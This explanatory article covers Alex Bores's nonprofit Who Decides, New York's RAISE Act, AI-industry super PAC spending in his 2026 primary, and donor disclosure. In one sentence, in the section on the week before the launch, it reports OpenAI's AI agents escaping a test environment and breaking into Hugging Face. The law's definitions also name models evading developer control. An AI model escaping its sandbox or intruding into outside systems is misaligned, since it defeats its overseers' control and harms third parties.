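# Who Decides: Alex Bores's $30 million effort to unite Democrats on AI regulation

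## Who is Alex Bores, and what led him to start the effort?

Who Decides is an American nonprofit that aims to unite Democratic candidates at every level of office behind a common agenda on artificial intelligence by the 2028 elections. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, launched it on 15 September 2026 with Anna Myers, his former chief of staff. Gioino (2026) reported in the Fortune article *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* that the group had raised $10 million by its launch day and hoped to raise another $20 million in 2027.

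The dispute behind the effort is about frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models, and the few companies that build them, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude). Congress has not passed a general law on the safety of these models. Some states have passed their own, and part of the industry wants a federal law that would override them, known as pre-emption. Bores wrote one of the state laws and ran for Congress on it. He lost in June 2026, after two camps within the AI industry spent millions of dollars for and against him.

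### From Palantir to the Assembly

Bores, who was 35 at the time of the primary, worked in the technology industry for nearly a decade before he entered politics. He spent part of that time at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies, and quit during Donald Trump's first term. He told voters he left because Palantir's work on immigration enforcement troubled him. The Associated Press noted that this history added to the tension of the later campaign.

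Bores won his Assembly seat in 2022 and took office in 2023. His district runs from Manhattan's Upper East Side through Midtown. In an essay for The Nation, *Alex Bores: Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, he describes himself as the first Democrat with a computer science degree to win any office in New York State. He leaves the Assembly at the end of 2026.

### What the RAISE Act requires

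Bores became known for the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which he sponsored in the Assembly and Andrew Gounardes sponsored in the State Senate. The legislature passed the original version in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. She signed the rewrite, which differs a good deal from the original, on 27 March 2026. The law firm Wiley Rein gives these dates in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The rewritten version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

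Under that final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained such a model and that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests its models for catastrophic risk, responds to the risks it finds and protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). With every new model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the state, it must also send officials a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

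"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

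Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

The June 2025 text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) was tougher than the final law. Most importantly, it forbade a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law has no such ban; a company must describe the model's risks and may then release it. The earlier bill's maximum fines were ten times higher, at $10 million and $30 million. It covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing,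 while the final law covers developers based on what they earn. The earlier bill also covered some smaller models that a company had trained on the output of a larger one.

A less conspicuous change narrowed when the theft of model weights counts as an incident. The first text required a company to report a theft that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, while the final text covers a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a laboratory's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the laboratory would probably have had to report the theft under the first text but might not have to under the final one.

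Hochul was responsible for most of this. She proposed replacing the bill with the wording of a weaker California law, and legislators then negotiated some of their provisions back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), an analysis by a firm that tracks state legislation, says she reportedly threatened a veto otherwise. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline, compared with California's 15 days, and secured the new office, which large developers must fund and which can write further rules. Two of Bores's original demands, outside audits of safety plans and protection for whistleblowers, had already been dropped before the legislature voted. His office thought New York's labour law mostly covered whistleblowers.

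So the law Bores ran for Congress on is mainly a disclosure law. He calls it the strongest AI safety law in the country, a fair claim given how few there are. His own team calls it a "first step", according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*. Even in this form, it faced opposition from Washington. About a week before Hochul signed it, Trump issued an executive order directing the Department of Justice to challenge "onerous" state AI laws.

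### The primary in New York's 12th district

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they give nothing to candidates and do not coordinate with them. It started in summer 2025 with more than $100 million in backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity. Its stated aim is to oppose policies that stifle innovation or help China overtake the United States in AI, and it wants Congress rather than the states to set the rules.

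In October 2025 Bores entered the Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler, who was retiring from the House of Representatives. The wealthy district covers the middle of Manhattan and is so heavily Democratic that the primary in effect decides who wins the seat. On 16 November Bores learned by phone that Leading the Future had chosen him as its first target and would spend "millions" against him. Three weeks later the figure was at least $10 million.

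Leading the Future gave the RAISE Act as its reason. Before Hochul signed the bill, the group's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, called it an example of state laws that would "slow American progress and open the door for China" (Newsio, 2025). The group later accepted the amended version, the Associated Press reported, but the group still opposed Bores, who wrote the bill.

Bores offered another explanation, that the group wanted to frighten everyone else. He said its founders had publicly stated that they meant to "make an example" of him. The choice of race lends this some support. Bores's main rival, fellow Assembly member Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same Act, but Leading the Future ran no comparable campaign against him. Molly White, an independent researcher and critic of the industry, argued in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), a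 National Public Radio report on the local station's site, that one new member of Congress would hardly change federal AI law, but that a victory for the group would serve as a threat to other candidates.

Before the advertisements began, Bores expected them to have little to do with AI policy, according to the magazine profile *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026). But an early one warned that laws like the RAISE Act would produce a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". As money arrived on Bores's side, Leading the Future switched to accusing him of having been bought by a competitor. His opponents in the primary took up the accusation. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, told Bores in a debate that he was in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

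Most of the money supporting Bores came from the network around Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic is one of the group's major funders. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who helps run the group, denied that it was Anthropic's tool and described the contest as between two philosophical movements, each with wealthy supporters. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, set up a separate super PAC for Bores and said he got involved because of the threats to make examples of candidates.

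Lasher won on 23 June 2026. Bores came second and Schlossberg third.

The result is hard to read as a verdict on AI regulation because the two leading candidates agreed on so much of it. Lasher also supported a moratorium on building data centres, and Carson had said before the vote that his side would "win either way". Lasher's other strengths included his experience as an aide to both Nadler and Michael Bloomberg, New York's former mayor. The Nation's *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* listed endorsements from both men and from many of the district's Democratic clubs.

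It is also unclear whether the attacks hurt Bores. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that he had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and National Public Radio's reporters judged that the heavy advertising had mostly raised his profile. But groups supporting him were also advertising heavily, and he was running his own campaign, so no one can say how much the attacks contributed to his rise.

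### What the spending totals count

Published figures for the race run from under $8 million to over $40 million. They cover different spenders.

| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $7.6 million | Leading the Future's spending against Bores, through a subsidiary, by mid-June | Associated Press |
| Over $10 million | Spending for Bores by groups with some Anthropic funding, by mid-June | Associated Press |
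| Over $23 million | Spending for and against Bores by groups with links to OpenAI or Anthropic | WYSU |
| Over $29 million | Spending for and against Bores by all AI and tech groups | WYSU |
| Over $40 million | All outside money in the race | Gioino |

The first two rows total about $18 million, so the jump to $23 million probably reflects a burst of spending just before the vote. Larsen's super PAC, at $3.3 million, accounts for a good part of the increase from $23 million to $29 million. "Outside money" in the last row means spending by groups other than the candidates' own campaigns, and this wider scope would explain the remaining $11 million or so. The amount spent against Bores remains unclear. On election night he said his opponents had spent over $10 million, which matches what Leading the Future had pledged, but in September Gioino still gave the figure as "more than $7.6 million".

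Whichever figure is right, by mid-June more AI money was supporting Bores than opposing him. That makes it harder to describe him as a lone candidate crushed by the industry, though he could not have known in November 2025 that he would get this support.

### The week before the launch

Gioino reports that the defeat helped lead to Who Decides. The timing of the launch made it look like a response to something else.

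On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon had worked for three years, at OpenAI and then Anthropic, on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He accused both companies of racing towards systems that improve themselves. The thread drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

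Coxon's warning had limits as testimony. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, but feared what the race would do to it later. He also said that current models pose no risk of extinction. But the warning was hard to dismiss because Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, publicly agreed with it. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, as International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reported. The public also remembered that in July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

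On 10 September Anthropic announced that it had stopped several attempts to use its models to develop biological weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for "pacing the frontier", with common safety standards and more access for independent experts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea.

Democrats were already demanding new AI rules when Barack Obama spoke with Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, at a party fundraiser on 10 September. According to Mint's *Barack Obama urges Democrats to develop a clear public AI safety plan*, Obama said that AI should be a "central agenda" item and that Democrats should put forward a public framework for developing and regulating it, then act if they won back the House in November. He also mentioned benefits, such as faster drug development. Jeffries agreed that AI needed decisive action. Trump, meanwhile, played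 down the dangers.

During his campaign, Bores had written that the Democratic leadership was telling candidates in competitive seats to avoid the subject of AI. Now a former president was telling them to campaign on it, though he offered no detailed programme. In *The Real Reason Obama's Harsh Warning to Dems About AI*, a column published on the day of the launch, Sargent (2026) argued that most Democrats already held more or less the right position but were making the case for it too narrowly.

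Who Decides had $10 million by the end of that week, so the effort must have been under way before it. But the week brought Bores attention from politicians. He told Gioino that seven "major presidential candidates" had been in touch since the primary, and 16 members of Congress since Coxon resigned.

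## What is Who Decides, and how is it meant to work?

Bores and Myers want Who Decides to work through organisations whose support Democratic candidates already seek: unions, parents' groups, educators, civil-rights groups and faith groups. Who Decides would fund some of their work on AI and bring them together, but it does not plan to write an AI policy for the Democratic Party itself. Each group would settle its own positions, and the positions they all share would become a common agenda. The groups would then put that agenda to candidates for every office up to president.

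Bores told Gioino that he is doing this now because most voters have no "answer key" for AI. On a familiar issue such as Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans, they have one in their heads and can tell at once whether a candidate agrees with them. On AI, he thinks even the questions are still "up for grabs". If so, a group that gets its questions asked in 2027 could shape the argument more cheaply than one that waits until 2028 and buys advertisements. But AI changes so quickly that an agenda agreed in 2027 could look dated by the general election, and the groups would have to be willing to reopen it.

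### Two earlier coalitions

Bores has tried parts of this before. He told Gioino that passing the RAISE Act took a coalition of 55 organisations, with interests ranging from AI policy in general to chatbots in schools. He said the opposition was always the same "small subset of Silicon Valley".

In 2025 he also founded a group chat for Democratic state lawmakers who work on AI. By March 2026 it had nine members, from New York, Massachusetts, Illinois, Colorado, Vermont and elsewhere. They share and adapt bill wording and discuss industry pressure, according to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026).

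These are real precedents, but for an easier task. The 55 organisations only had to decide whether to support an existing bill, and the lawmakers in the chat already wanted to regulate AI and knew how to draft a law. Who Decides starts earlier, with groups that may have no AI policy, and a party's agenda has no text to sign and no final vote. The RAISE Act also shows that a coalition's power can be limited, since the 55 organisations did not stop Hochul from rewriting the bill once it reached her desk.

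### From separate positions to a shared floor

The first step is to give the partners money and bring them together. A teachers' union or a network of churches has members with strong feelings about AI but probably no employee whose job is to turn those feelings into policy, and a grant can pay for one.

Trusted partners also help with an accusation Bores faced in the primary, when his opponents said he was fighting one AI company's war against another. It's much harder to say that about a nurses' union, although critics could still ask who funded the union's AI work.

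Each partner then works out its own positions. In a hypothetical case, the teachers might want limits on chatbots in classrooms, a civil-rights group might want checks on software that screens job applicants, and a parents' group might want age limits on AI companions. If all three also wanted new models tested by outsiders before release, that testing would go into what Bores calls the "shared floor", the minimum that every group wants. The teachers could still campaign for their classroom limits.

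This makes it easy for a group to join, because the group gives nothing up, but the set of proposals that every group backs can only shrink as more join. If each group had an 80% chance of backing any given proposal, and decided independently, five groups would all back it about 33% of the time and ten groups only about 11% of the time. Real allies don't decide independently, because they talk to each other and trade favours, and getting them to do so is much of the point of convening them. Even so, a broad coalition will tend to agree on less, or on vaguer things. There is no public record of how Who Decides would handle a proposal that nine groups supported and one opposed.

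The next part of the plan is quarterly opinion polling, both nationally and in individual states. The polls would let the coalition drop proposals that voters dislike and find wording that people understand. State polls would also help persuade candidates, because someone running in Georgia will care more about what Georgians think than about a national average.

Quarterly polling makes sense for an issue on which so much changed in a single week in September, but it will miss small changes within one state. A poll of 500 people has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, so support would have to move by roughly six points between quarters before anyone could be confident that it had changed.

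### Putting the floor to candidates

Who Decides lists four ways of reaching candidates: briefings, questionnaires, forums and endorsements. Each serves a different purpose, and they work best in roughly that order.

Briefings are for candidates who don't yet know what they think, and there may be plenty of them. At a rally in September, Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia and possible presidential contender, complained of an "ancient establishment, barely capable of email", according to an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News. A private briefing lets a politician ask basic questions without embarrassment. It also lets the coalition explain its proposals before the industry's lobbyists explain theirs.

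Questionnaires get candidates to commit to positions in writing. American unions and advocacy groups routinely send them to candidates before deciding whom to support, and many publish the answers. If ten groups each add the same question about AI, a candidate has to answer it for ten groups whose help they want. Those groups can then point to the written answer if the candidate wins. The question needs to be specific, because almost anyone can say yes to "Do you support responsible AI?" Asking whether the government should be able to block the release of a dangerous model would show who actually agrees.

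At forums, candidates answer questions in front of a group's members. Somebody can ask a follow-up question, and rivals can hear each other's answers. In a crowded primary, forums may influence candidates more than the questionnaire, because once one candidate promises something popular, the others have to match it or explain why they won't.

The reward for candidates is an endorsement from the partner groups. An AI group's endorsement would bring a candidate little except perhaps money, while a large union's can bring volunteers and its members' votes. Not every partner will be able to endorse, because federal tax law bars most charities from endorsing candidates. Unions can, and so can social welfare nonprofits, which are tax-exempt under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code.

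This approach is very different from that of the super PACs in Bores's primary, where each camp tried to elect or defeat one candidate. A questionnaire would hardly have separated the two leading candidates in that race, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. By the logic of Who Decides, that would be a success, because whichever Democrat won would already share its position.

### The eleven states

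Gioino says the group will target 11 "battleground states" through organisations already active there. The term is loose, because the list combines two groups of states. Six vote first in the 2028 Democratic presidential primaries, and seven are the swing states that the parties contested hardest in 2024, all of which Trump won. Nevada and Michigan are in both groups, so the total is 11. The primary dates below come from Iowa Public Radio's *DNC approves 2028 presidential nominating cycle, leaving Iowa out* (2026).

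| State | Early primary, 2028 | Electoral votes | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina | 22 January | 9 | Primary |
| Nevada | 1 February | 6 | Both |
| New Hampshire | 8 February | 4 | Both, mainly the primary |
| New Mexico | 15 February | 5 | Both, mainly the primary |
| Michigan | 22 February | 15 | Both |
| Virginia | 29 February | 13 | Both, mainly the primary |
| Arizona | None | 11 | General election |
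| Georgia | None | 16 | General election |
| North Carolina | None | 16 | General election |
| Pennsylvania | None | 19 | General election |
| Wisconsin | None | 10 | General election |

New Hampshire, New Mexico and Virginia are debatable as swing states, because Kamala Harris, the Democratic nominee, won all three in 2024 by between about three and six points. Los Angeles Times' *Democrats’ 2028 presidential calendar set* (2026) reports that the early calendar includes swing states worth 43 electoral votes, a total that requires counting all three along with Nevada and Michigan. South Carolina is not a swing state, and Democrats do not expect to carry it in November 2028. But it votes first, and its Democratic primary did more than Iowa or New Hampshire to decide the nominations of 2008, 2016 and 2020.

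The Democratic National Committee, which runs the national party, approved the calendar in Austin on 15 August 2026 (DNC, 2026). Bores launched Who Decides a month later, so his list fits the new calendar and leaves out Iowa, which voted first for decades.

New Hampshire could still vote out of turn. State law requires it to hold the first primary, and in 2024 it defied the party and voted before South Carolina. The party withdrew its official recognition of that contest, and its chair, Ken Martin, has signalled a heavier punishment if the state does it again, according to CBS News' *South Carolina to hold first 2028 Democratic presidential primary, DNC vote confirms*. This is a small risk for Who Decides. If New Hampshire moved its primary up, the group would have less time there, but the same six states would still vote early.

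The calendar also helps to explain the choice of partners. Black voters can make up more than half of the Democratic primary electorate in South Carolina. Nevada and New Mexico have many Latino voters, and the Los Angeles Times names union members as another group that candidates will have to win over early. With no obvious front-runner for 2028, many presidential hopefuls will be seeking support from unions, churches and civil-rights organisations in these states anyway.

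Who Decides picked its 11 states for a presidential race, which conflicts somewhat with its aim of reaching candidates "at every level". It left out New York and California, although both have passed laws on frontier AI and elect many Democrats. The map is still of some use for lower offices, since eight of the states are also due to elect a senator in 2028 and Virginia elects its whole legislature in November 2027.

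But presidential contenders may need the least persuading. Soon after the launch, the Associated Press found them eager to talk about AI, while candidates in many local races avoided the subject, some because they feared the kind of spending Bores had faced. At a rally in a competitive House district in New York, the Democrat Cait Conley drew cheers for promising to ban data centres but did not directly mention AI or its risks. If this pattern holds, persuading candidates like Conley will be harder and perhaps more useful, and much of that work will be outside the 11 states.

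### What $30 million buys

Who Decides hopes to have $30 million by the end of 2027. Split evenly among the 11 states, that is about $2.7 million each, or roughly $105,000 per state per month over the 26 months from the launch to the 2028 election.

The real figure will be lower, because an even split leaves nothing for national staff, national polls or work with presidential campaigns. If a third of the money went on those, each state would get about $1.8 million, or $70,000 a month. One national poll and 11 state polls every quarter for two years would make 96 polls. At an assumed price of $50,000 each, they would cost $4.8 million, nearly a sixth of the budget, though Who Decides may well poll fewer states.

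An even split is also unlikely, because the same $2.7 million comes to nearly $2 per resident in New Hampshire and about 20 cents in Pennsylvania. New Hampshire's members of Congress often say that meeting voters matters more than super PAC money in a small state, and forums and questionnaires should have the most effect in places like that.

Outside groups spent over $40 million on Bores's primary in a single congressional district. That is a third more than Who Decides hopes to raise in total, and about 15 times what each state would get if its money were split evenly. AI and tech groups spent about $29 million of it, which is close to Who Decides' full target. Some of the spending had nothing to do with AI. Fortune (2026) reported three days after the vote that Lasher had benefited from a single $10 million contribution, which would account for most of the rest. Think Big, the subsidiary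 that Leading the Future used against Bores, spent over $8 million on the race, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, or nearly three times an even state share.

Bores told Gioino that Who Decides isn't trying to outspend Leading the Future or its allied advocacy group, Build American AI, though he wishes he had the resources. Scripps News put Leading the Future's funding at $125 million and Public First Action's at $80 million, so Who Decides would have less than either even if it reached its $30 million target.

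The comparison is a little unfair to him, because the super PACs were buying advertising in one of the country's most expensive media markets. Who Decides mostly needs to pay for staff time, grants, meetings and polls. Its partners already have offices, members and mailing lists, and $70,000 a month could pay for several organisers and a few small grants. That seems enough to get a question about AI into the questionnaires of a state's main Democratic groups, but it is far too little to defend a candidate who gives the right answer and then faces an $8 million advertising campaign.

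When the money arrives may matter as much as the total. The first primary is on 22 January 2028, 16 months after the launch, and all six early states vote within 38 days. Who Decides still has to raise two-thirds of its budget, in the same year that its partners have to develop their positions, agree on a floor and question the candidates. Money that arrives in late 2027 will be too late for most of that work in South Carolina. The $10 million already in hand comes to about $900,000 per state.

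### The record so far

The group's only known product from its first 12 weeks is an opinion poll, which Gold (2026) reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* the morning after the launch. The pollsters questioned 1,502 registered voters in September. Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI, and half of the voters said AI was moving too fast. When asked which issues they cared about, voters ranked AI last of 13.

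The first finding is close to a test of the group's own name and slogan, and it would be surprising if many people had sided with the billionaires. The ranking is more informative because an AI campaign group would not have hoped for it. It also suggests why Bores wants to work through organisations that people join for other reasons. Someone who ranks AI thirteenth is unlikely to join an AI group but may already belong to a union or a church.

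Within days of the launch, Bores told the Associated Press that "the salience of this issue has climbed dramatically", meaning that AI now matters more to voters. He praised governors who had stopped waiting for the federal government to act. Gavin Newsom of California had just signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had set out his own measures. Bores said that federal action was still needed but that governors had to do their part.

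He also said that local anger about AI so often falls on data centres because they are "the first time that AI is meeting democracy". A town can refuse planning permission for a data centre, but nobody gets to vote on the release of a model. Who Decides is, in effect, an attempt to give people another way to have a say over AI.

Beyond the poll and the interviews, no new hires, named partner organisations, events or policy positions had become public by early December 2026. The group's plan is for partners to settle their positions before it adopts its own, so the lack of positions is expected. The lack of named partners matters more, because every later step depends on them. Partners may have signed up privately, and many political groups were busy with the midterm elections until November, but outsiders cannot yet tell whether the organisations that Democrats trust want to work with Bores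 on this.

Other Democrats are working on a similar problem. In July 2026, alumni of the Obama and Biden administrations started the American Innovation Policy Forum, which aims to define a centre-left view of AI before 2028 and plans listening sessions around the country (Axios, *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative*, 2026). After the midterms, Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that had spent $6.5 million supporting candidates who wanted more regulation, announced research into how to talk to voters about AI, with an initial $1.1 million in funding (Riccardi, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*).

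Who Decides has far more money than that project, and it is the only one of the three built to get existing organisations to agree. But all three want to shape what Democrats say about AI in 2028, and two of them plan to do so partly by researching what voters want to hear. Candidates could end up with three sets of advice, which is awkward for a group meant to create unity. Bores could avoid some of this overlap by bringing the other two into his coalition, but there is no public sign so far that he has.

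## Who pays for it, and does the money compromise it?

By early December 2026, Who Decides had not publicly named any of its donors. At the launch, Gioino called the group a "nonprofit" but didn't say which kind, and no public filing shows which kind it is.

The timing suggests that a few people gave most of the money. Who Decides had the $10 million on the day it announced itself, 12 weeks after Bores lost his primary. Raising that much would have taken 200,000 gifts of $50 to a group that almost nobody had heard of, so Bores or his allies probably asked wealthy people in private. Those people may work for an AI company, own shares in one or have nothing to do with the industry.

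Because of election records, the public knows much more about the AI money in Bores's primary than about the funding of Who Decides. But someone who paid for advertisements in June did not necessarily pay for Who Decides in September. No public evidence shows that Anthropic, its staff or Public First Action has given the new group anything.

### What the law would make public

The group's legal form determines whether it can endorse candidates and how much outsiders can learn about its money.

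Since 1954, the tax code has barred section 501(c)(3) charities from supporting or opposing any candidate for office. Donors can deduct their gifts to these charities from their taxable income, so other taxpayers in effect cover part of each gift. The usual defence of the ban is that nobody should have to subsidise somebody else's candidate. Charities can still hold forums and send out questionnaires if they treat all candidates alike, and they can do limited lobbying.

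Who Decides would have trouble qualifying as a charity because it wants to help one party, the Democrats, prepare for 2028. In 1989 the US Tax Court denied charity status to the American Campaign Academy, a school for campaign workers, because its training mainly benefited Republicans.

A 501(c)(4) social welfare nonprofit fits the plan better. It can lobby without limit, and it can endorse candidates and spend on elections as long as this is not its main activity. Lawyers often take that to mean less than half of its spending, though the IRS has never set a figure. Its donors get no tax deduction. Public First Action and Build American AI are both 501(c)(4)s. Who Decides probably is too, perhaps with a charity alongside for polling and education, but that is a guess based on its plans.

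Neither a charity nor a social welfare nonprofit would have to reveal its donors to the public. Both file a public annual return, Form 990, which gives total income and spending, the pay of senior staff, and the name of each American organisation that received more than $5,000 in grants. A charity must also name its large donors to the IRS, which keeps those names from the public. Since 2020, social welfare nonprofits have not had to give the IRS those names.

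Election law requires more disclosure, but only from groups that spend on elections. Candidates, parties and political committees must identify everyone who gives them more than $200 in an election cycle, as the Brennan Center for Justice (2026), a policy institute at New York University, explains in a brief that calls for reform. A social welfare nonprofit that buys advertisements urging people to vote for a federal candidate must report the spending and name anyone who gave for that purpose, but donors can avoid being named by not stating a purpose. If the nonprofit gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC lists the nonprofit as the donor, and the nonprofit's own donors stay anonymous. These rules would not normally apply to briefings, polls and grants to partners, which make up most of what Who Decides plans.

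If the group keeps its accounts by calendar year, its first return is due on 17 May 2027, and it can extend the deadline to 15 November. The return for 2027, when the group hopes to raise most of its money, is due in May 2028, after all six early states have voted. With an extension, the group could file it as late as eight days after the general election.

The tax returns would still show which partners had received grants. Some donors might also be identifiable from their own filings, since Public First Action would have to list any grant to Who Decides on its return, and private foundations must publish their grants too. A donation from a rich individual would not appear in any public record.

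### Anthropic's money in the primary

Published figures for Anthropic's support of Public First Action differ because the company gave twice. It announced a $20 million gift on 12 February (Anthropic, 2026) and a second on 21 July that brought the total to $40 million (Anthropic, 2026). Only the first gift came before the 23 June primary, so $20 million is the right figure for that race and $40 million for the year. Gioino's article still used the $20 million figure in September.

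Anthropic's share of the network's money is also easy to overstate. A week after the primary, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not added to its first gift, which puts its share at about a quarter. Scripps News later attributed half of the $80 million to Anthropic, probably by dividing the company's July total by the group's June total. If Anthropic's second gift came on top of the $80 million, its share rose to about 40%.

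Anthropic says Public First Action cannot use either gift to influence the election of any candidate, so it would be wrong to say that Anthropic bought advertisements for Bores. Before the primary, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million of the money Public First Action had passed to its super PACs must have come from other donors, whom the group declined to name.

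The restriction matters less than it seems to. A company that pays for a group's staff, research and public education frees other donors' money for campaigns. NDTV's *AI Firm Anthropic Donates $20 Million To Support AI Regulation Lobbying* points out that federal law also lets such groups run issue advertisements that do not ask for a vote. One week after Anthropic announced its first gift, Public First Action's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support Bores, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

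Anthropic employees can give to campaigns without any such restriction, and many did. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) found in federal filings that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million in May to the network's main super PAC, which can spend it for or against candidates. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* puts gifts from other employees in the same quarter at $2.15 million.

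Employees also gave directly to candidates who favour stricter rules, including Bores. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations from Anthropic staff, worth more than $880,000, by the end of March 2026. These came from only about 70 people, who gave an average of over $12,500 each. OpenAI's employees had given more than $300,000, and many of the largest donors appeared to work on safety. This suggests a network of people worried about AI, some of them at OpenAI, whose president was helping to fund Bores's opponents.

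Bores depended on this network from early on. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reports that three quarters of his campaign donations came from outside New York, in large part from wealthy AI safety advocates. One super PAC that advertised for him had a single donor through the end of 2025, the Anthropic employee Daniel Ziegler. Another, DREAM NYC, had such close ties to his campaign that a government accountability group raised concerns about possible illegal coordination, Transformer reported.

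### The charge of capture

Critics say Anthropic wants regulation to hinder its competitors, an argument that PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) relays from The Wall Street Journal. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a profile of the network, mentions similar suspicions. Some of what Anthropic asks for would help its business. It wants tighter export controls on advanced chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's output), and both would make it harder for Chinese rivals to compete. It also wants compulsory testing and strong security for the most powerful models, which would cost less for a company that already does much of this.

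People with a stake in Anthropic helped pay for Bores's campaign, and he lost. Three months later, he had $10 million from unnamed donors for Who Decides, to persuade the Democratic Party to adopt an agenda on AI regulation. A critic could argue that if the donors are the same people, they are pursuing through unions and churches what they failed to get through an election, and that voters are less likely to notice.

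This doesn't require Bores to be corrupt or insincere. He may believe everything he says, and donors may have picked him for that reason. Many people have sincere views about AI, but very few get $10 million to promote them.

Two days after the launch, Crozier (2026) made the broader charge in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that Anthropic's allies were backing organisations that warn the public about AI. Who Decides has not disclosed its donor list, which makes it hard to show that it is different from those organisations.

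Leading the Future, which attacked Bores in the primary as a competitor's candidate, has made no known statement about Who Decides. It presents itself as a supporter of sensible rules and promises "a positive, forward-looking agenda for AI innovation" on its website. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, told CNBC that lawmakers needed to find the right regulatory structure and that "it is so important that we do this now and urgently."

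Leading the Future is the more open of the two networks about its donors. Transformer notes that its super PAC names all its donors, while Public First Action, whose top policy issue is "Accountability and Transparency", hides most of its own. But Leading the Future's openness has limits. It funds Build American AI, which almost certainly has other, undisclosed donors. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also gives to Leading the Future in a "personal capacity", which lets OpenAI say it is staying out of the midterms.

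### The replies

Bores dismissed the attacks on him in November 2025, saying that his opponents were "searching for a boogeyman", according to Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. That barely answers a question about donors. A better answer is that the donors came to him because of a position he already held. New York's legislature passed his RAISE Act in June 2025, months before Public First Action existed and eight months before Anthropic gave it any money.

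The design of Who Decides also offers some protection, because the partner groups are meant to write their own agendas and a donor could not simply dictate the policies. But someone still has to choose which groups get grants. A donor who cared about biological weapons and not about chatbots in schools could get a good deal of influence by having a say in that choice.

Anthropic replies that effective rules mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". The RAISE Act partly supports this. Regulatory capture typically gives a big company rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow, but the Act's heaviest duties do not apply to small developers. Anthropic has also asked for governments to be able to slow or block the release of dangerous models, including its own. A company could want this for selfish reasons if it expected its rivals' models to be held back more often, but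 it would be taking a considerable risk. Suspicion of self-interest seems more reasonable on export controls and distillation, where Anthropic's commercial interest and its stated concern for safety favor the same policies.

Campaign-finance reformers disagree about how much the differences between AI donors matter. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) groups OpenAI and Anthropic among a small number of donors whose money drowns out everybody else. It calls for fuller disclosure, stricter separation between outside groups and candidates, and eventually an end to unlimited election spending by companies and billionaires. On this view, it hardly matters which company has the better policies, because neither should be able to buy this much attention for them.

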